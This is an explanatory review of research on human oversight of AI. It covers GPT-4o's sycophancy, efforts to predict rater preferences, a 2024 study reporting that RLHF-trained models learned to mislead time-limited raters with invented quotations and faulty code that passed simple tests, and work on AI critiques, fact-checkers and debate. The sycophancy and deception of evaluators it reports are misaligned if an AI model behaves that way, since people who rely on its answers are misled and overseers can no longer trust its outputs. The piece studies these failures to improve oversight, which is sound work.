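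A larger trial wouldn't have exposed the sycophancy, because the users' approval was a result of it. A few people with long experience of earlier models noticed the problem, which the aggregate figures didn't show. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also said it would revise how it uses feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

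*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises earlier research in which sycophancy tended to increase with model size, but Prolific found that newer models in HUMAINE are no more flattering than older ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were among the least flattering in the comparisons they won. A flagship model that Prolific doesn't name, and that may also be OpenAI's, went from among the most flattering to roughly neutral in one generation. Developers can evidently train against the bias when they look for it.

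As models become more equal in substance, raters more often choose between them on superficial qualities. The share of contests decided this way rose from 6.6% in mid-2025 towards 9% in 2026.

### Guessing which answer a person will pick

If software could predict people's choices, developers could work out which qualities drive them and would need fewer raters. Prolific tried this with its HUMAINE votes. It measured everything it could about each conversation, including length, structure, hedging, flattery and an AI judge's quality scores, and trained a model to predict the winner. The predictions were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Three more ambitious attempts barely changed that:

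- An AI judge read both sides and named the winner itself, in one version with the rater's own past reasoning to guide it. Accuracy moved by about a point.
- A statistical model sorted votes into hidden classes with different preferences, which gave no improvement.
- A language model explained choices whose outcome it knew, and the team turned its explanations into new features, such as naming sources or committing to a recommendation. When the AI scored these features without knowing who had won, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

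The language model's explanations sounded convincing but were rationalisations after the fact. The reasons GPT-4o gave for Chatbot Arena votes may be rationalisations too.

Prolific notes that a single factor explains 65% of the variance in the five ratings, and says the closeness of this figure to 66% is "probably not a coincidence". It argues that if a rating is mostly one overall impression, a predictor can at best recover that impression.

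But the two percentages measure different things. If raters tossed a coin to pick a winner and then favoured that model on all five questions, one factor would explain 100% of the variance, yet nobody could predict the winner more than half the time. If raters instead always chose the shorter conversation overall and answered the other four questions at random, software could predict every overall winner, but one factor would explain only a small part of the variance. The figures also no longer match when converted to the same unit. If each side wins half the time, 66% accuracy means a correlation of 0.32 between predictions and choices, so the predictions explain about 10% of the variation in choices.

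A better test is to ask the same people to judge the same pairs again. If they repeated their choice 90% of the time, an ideal predictor could be right at least 90% of the time, and the 66% that Prolific's software achieved would be far below the limit. If they repeated it only 60% of the time, even an ideal predictor would be right between 60% and 72% of the time, and 66% would be close to the limit. Prolific had planned such a study but not yet run it by June 2026, so nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

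### Wrong answers that convince

A rater's wrong choice hardly matters in a chat about dinner recipes, but it matters a great deal when the rater can't tell that a program or a medical claim is wrong. The best-known study of this is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Raters had three minutes to check an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to check a program. After RLHF, the models were hardly more accurate, but raters accepted far more of their wrong answers. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from under half to about two thirds. The trained models invented more believable quotations, contradicted themselves less and wrote faulty programs that still passed the few simple tests raters tried.

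Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious flaws in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The software had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions had no answer in the remaining text, and the reward model never saw the story at all. The language model couldn't learn to answer correctly, so it learned to sound convincing. Chandna and colleagues retested one setting with both problems fixed and a newer model, and training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

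They didn't repeat the human part of the study, and its basic result still stands. People with only three minutes accept many polished wrong arguments. The study is no longer evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such arguments. It may still accurately describe what happens when a task is too hard for the model and the reward can't detect errors, since the model can then improve only its persuasiveness.

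*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's explanation helps people catch its mistakes. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a mathematics test judged whether answers to competition problems were correct. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. With about 150 judgements in each condition, that drop could easily be chance, but the working wasn't much help.

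For larger comparisons, Zhu and colleagues used AI judges in place of students. The most accurate models tended to write the explanations that were least useful for spotting errors, especially when the answer was wrong. The researchers also followed one small open model, Tulu 3.1 8B, through its training. When judges had accepted a wrong answer without seeing an explanation, showing them the model's working led them to reject it 72% of the time before preference training and 60% afterwards. Preference training may have removed clumsy phrasing that had made errors easier to spot. This result supports Wen and colleagues' suspicion without depending on their code, although it comes from AI judges rather than people.

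Explanations became more useful when they contained information from outside the original answer. Those for mathematics compared the model's solution with its other attempts and pointed out any disagreements, while those for factual questions included the results of a fact-check. Rewording the explanation or expressing confidence more carefully didn't help. This fits *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), in which evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, none of which shows that an answer is correct.

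### Experts, practice and sources

One remedy is to hire people who know the subject. The researchers who checked the assertive answers in Hosking and colleagues' study found about eleven times as many factual errors as the crowd workers did. But experts also disagree with each other. On TASTE's research proposals, experienced researchers beat the best model but would match a colleague's firm preference only about 77% of the time.

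Practice also helps. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people on Prolific to check individual sentences from Gemini's answers. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, when the same pool had more experience. Some of that gain may come from weaker raters dropping out.

The study's main purpose was to combine people with an AI fact-checker. The AI searched the web, checked each sentence 50 times and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the 50 checks that gave that verdict. When its confidence was above 62%, its verdict stood. People decided the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time.

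| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| One rater | 75.1% |
| Majority of raters | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people deciding the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's sources | 91.3% |

The last two results are slightly inflated, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences. The "correct" labels came from careful human raters, who also make mistakes. Still, this is one of the few studies in which people improved on an AI that was better than they were overall. It worked because people handled only the cases where the AI was weak.

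Raters' accuracy depended on what they were shown. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual raters without help were right 69.3% of the time, and those who saw the AI's search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time. These sources raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own verdict was correct, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 84% to 86% of the time when the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Over all 280 sentences, these gains and losses cancelled out.

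Once raters had more practice, even the sources no longer helped them judge, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made their judgments worse than if they had worked alone. A developer therefore can't assume from one test that a tool will keep helping the same raters.

Giving people more time to investigate doesn't always help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers from GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. One group also got research advice from GPT-4. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, including the wrong ones. People who expect an answer to be right tend to search for pages that confirm it.

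### Critiques and debate

An AI can also write a critique that points out possible mistakes, so the rater only has to check those. OpenAI trained CriticGPT to find bugs in code. In Jain and colleagues' summary of the results, it did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. A critique can also narrow what a rater looks for. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small study of scientific peer review in which a detailed AI critique covered a wide range of points but influenced which problems the human reviewers noticed.

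In a debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Each side is meant to expose the other's errors, so that the judge doesn't have to find them alone. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people and ten little-known scientific subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical cells built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.

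| What people saw or did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI adviser arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The debate clearly corrected some false beliefs, while the single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time, did not. The debate percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points, so people who had read a debate may still have been little better than the 50% expected by chance. When Carro and colleagues asked about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which was not statistically significant.

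AI judges gained less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Discussion among judges could also make their judgments worse. When the judges on a panel were alike, those in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

Other tests with people were less encouraging. Jain and colleagues showed raters a short debate about each uncertain sentence. The debates didn't help when the AI was right or hurt when it was wrong, possibly because raters ignored them. Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people to answer difficult questions with help from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half first read arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong but not overall, so it presumably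 made them less accurate on the questions GPT-4 got right.

A rater who always accepted GPT-4's answer would have scored 75% in that experiment, which is a useful baseline for any form of assistance. Recchia and colleagues also re-analysed a well-known 2022 study in which people talking to a language model beat both unaided people and the model alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the apparent benefit of working together may have come from people answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest, which helps only while people know things the model doesn't.

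Every method of supervision becomes less reliable as the gap in ability between supervisor and model widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes research in which weaker models supervised stronger ones in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength, but in all four games supervision failed more often as the stronger model improved.
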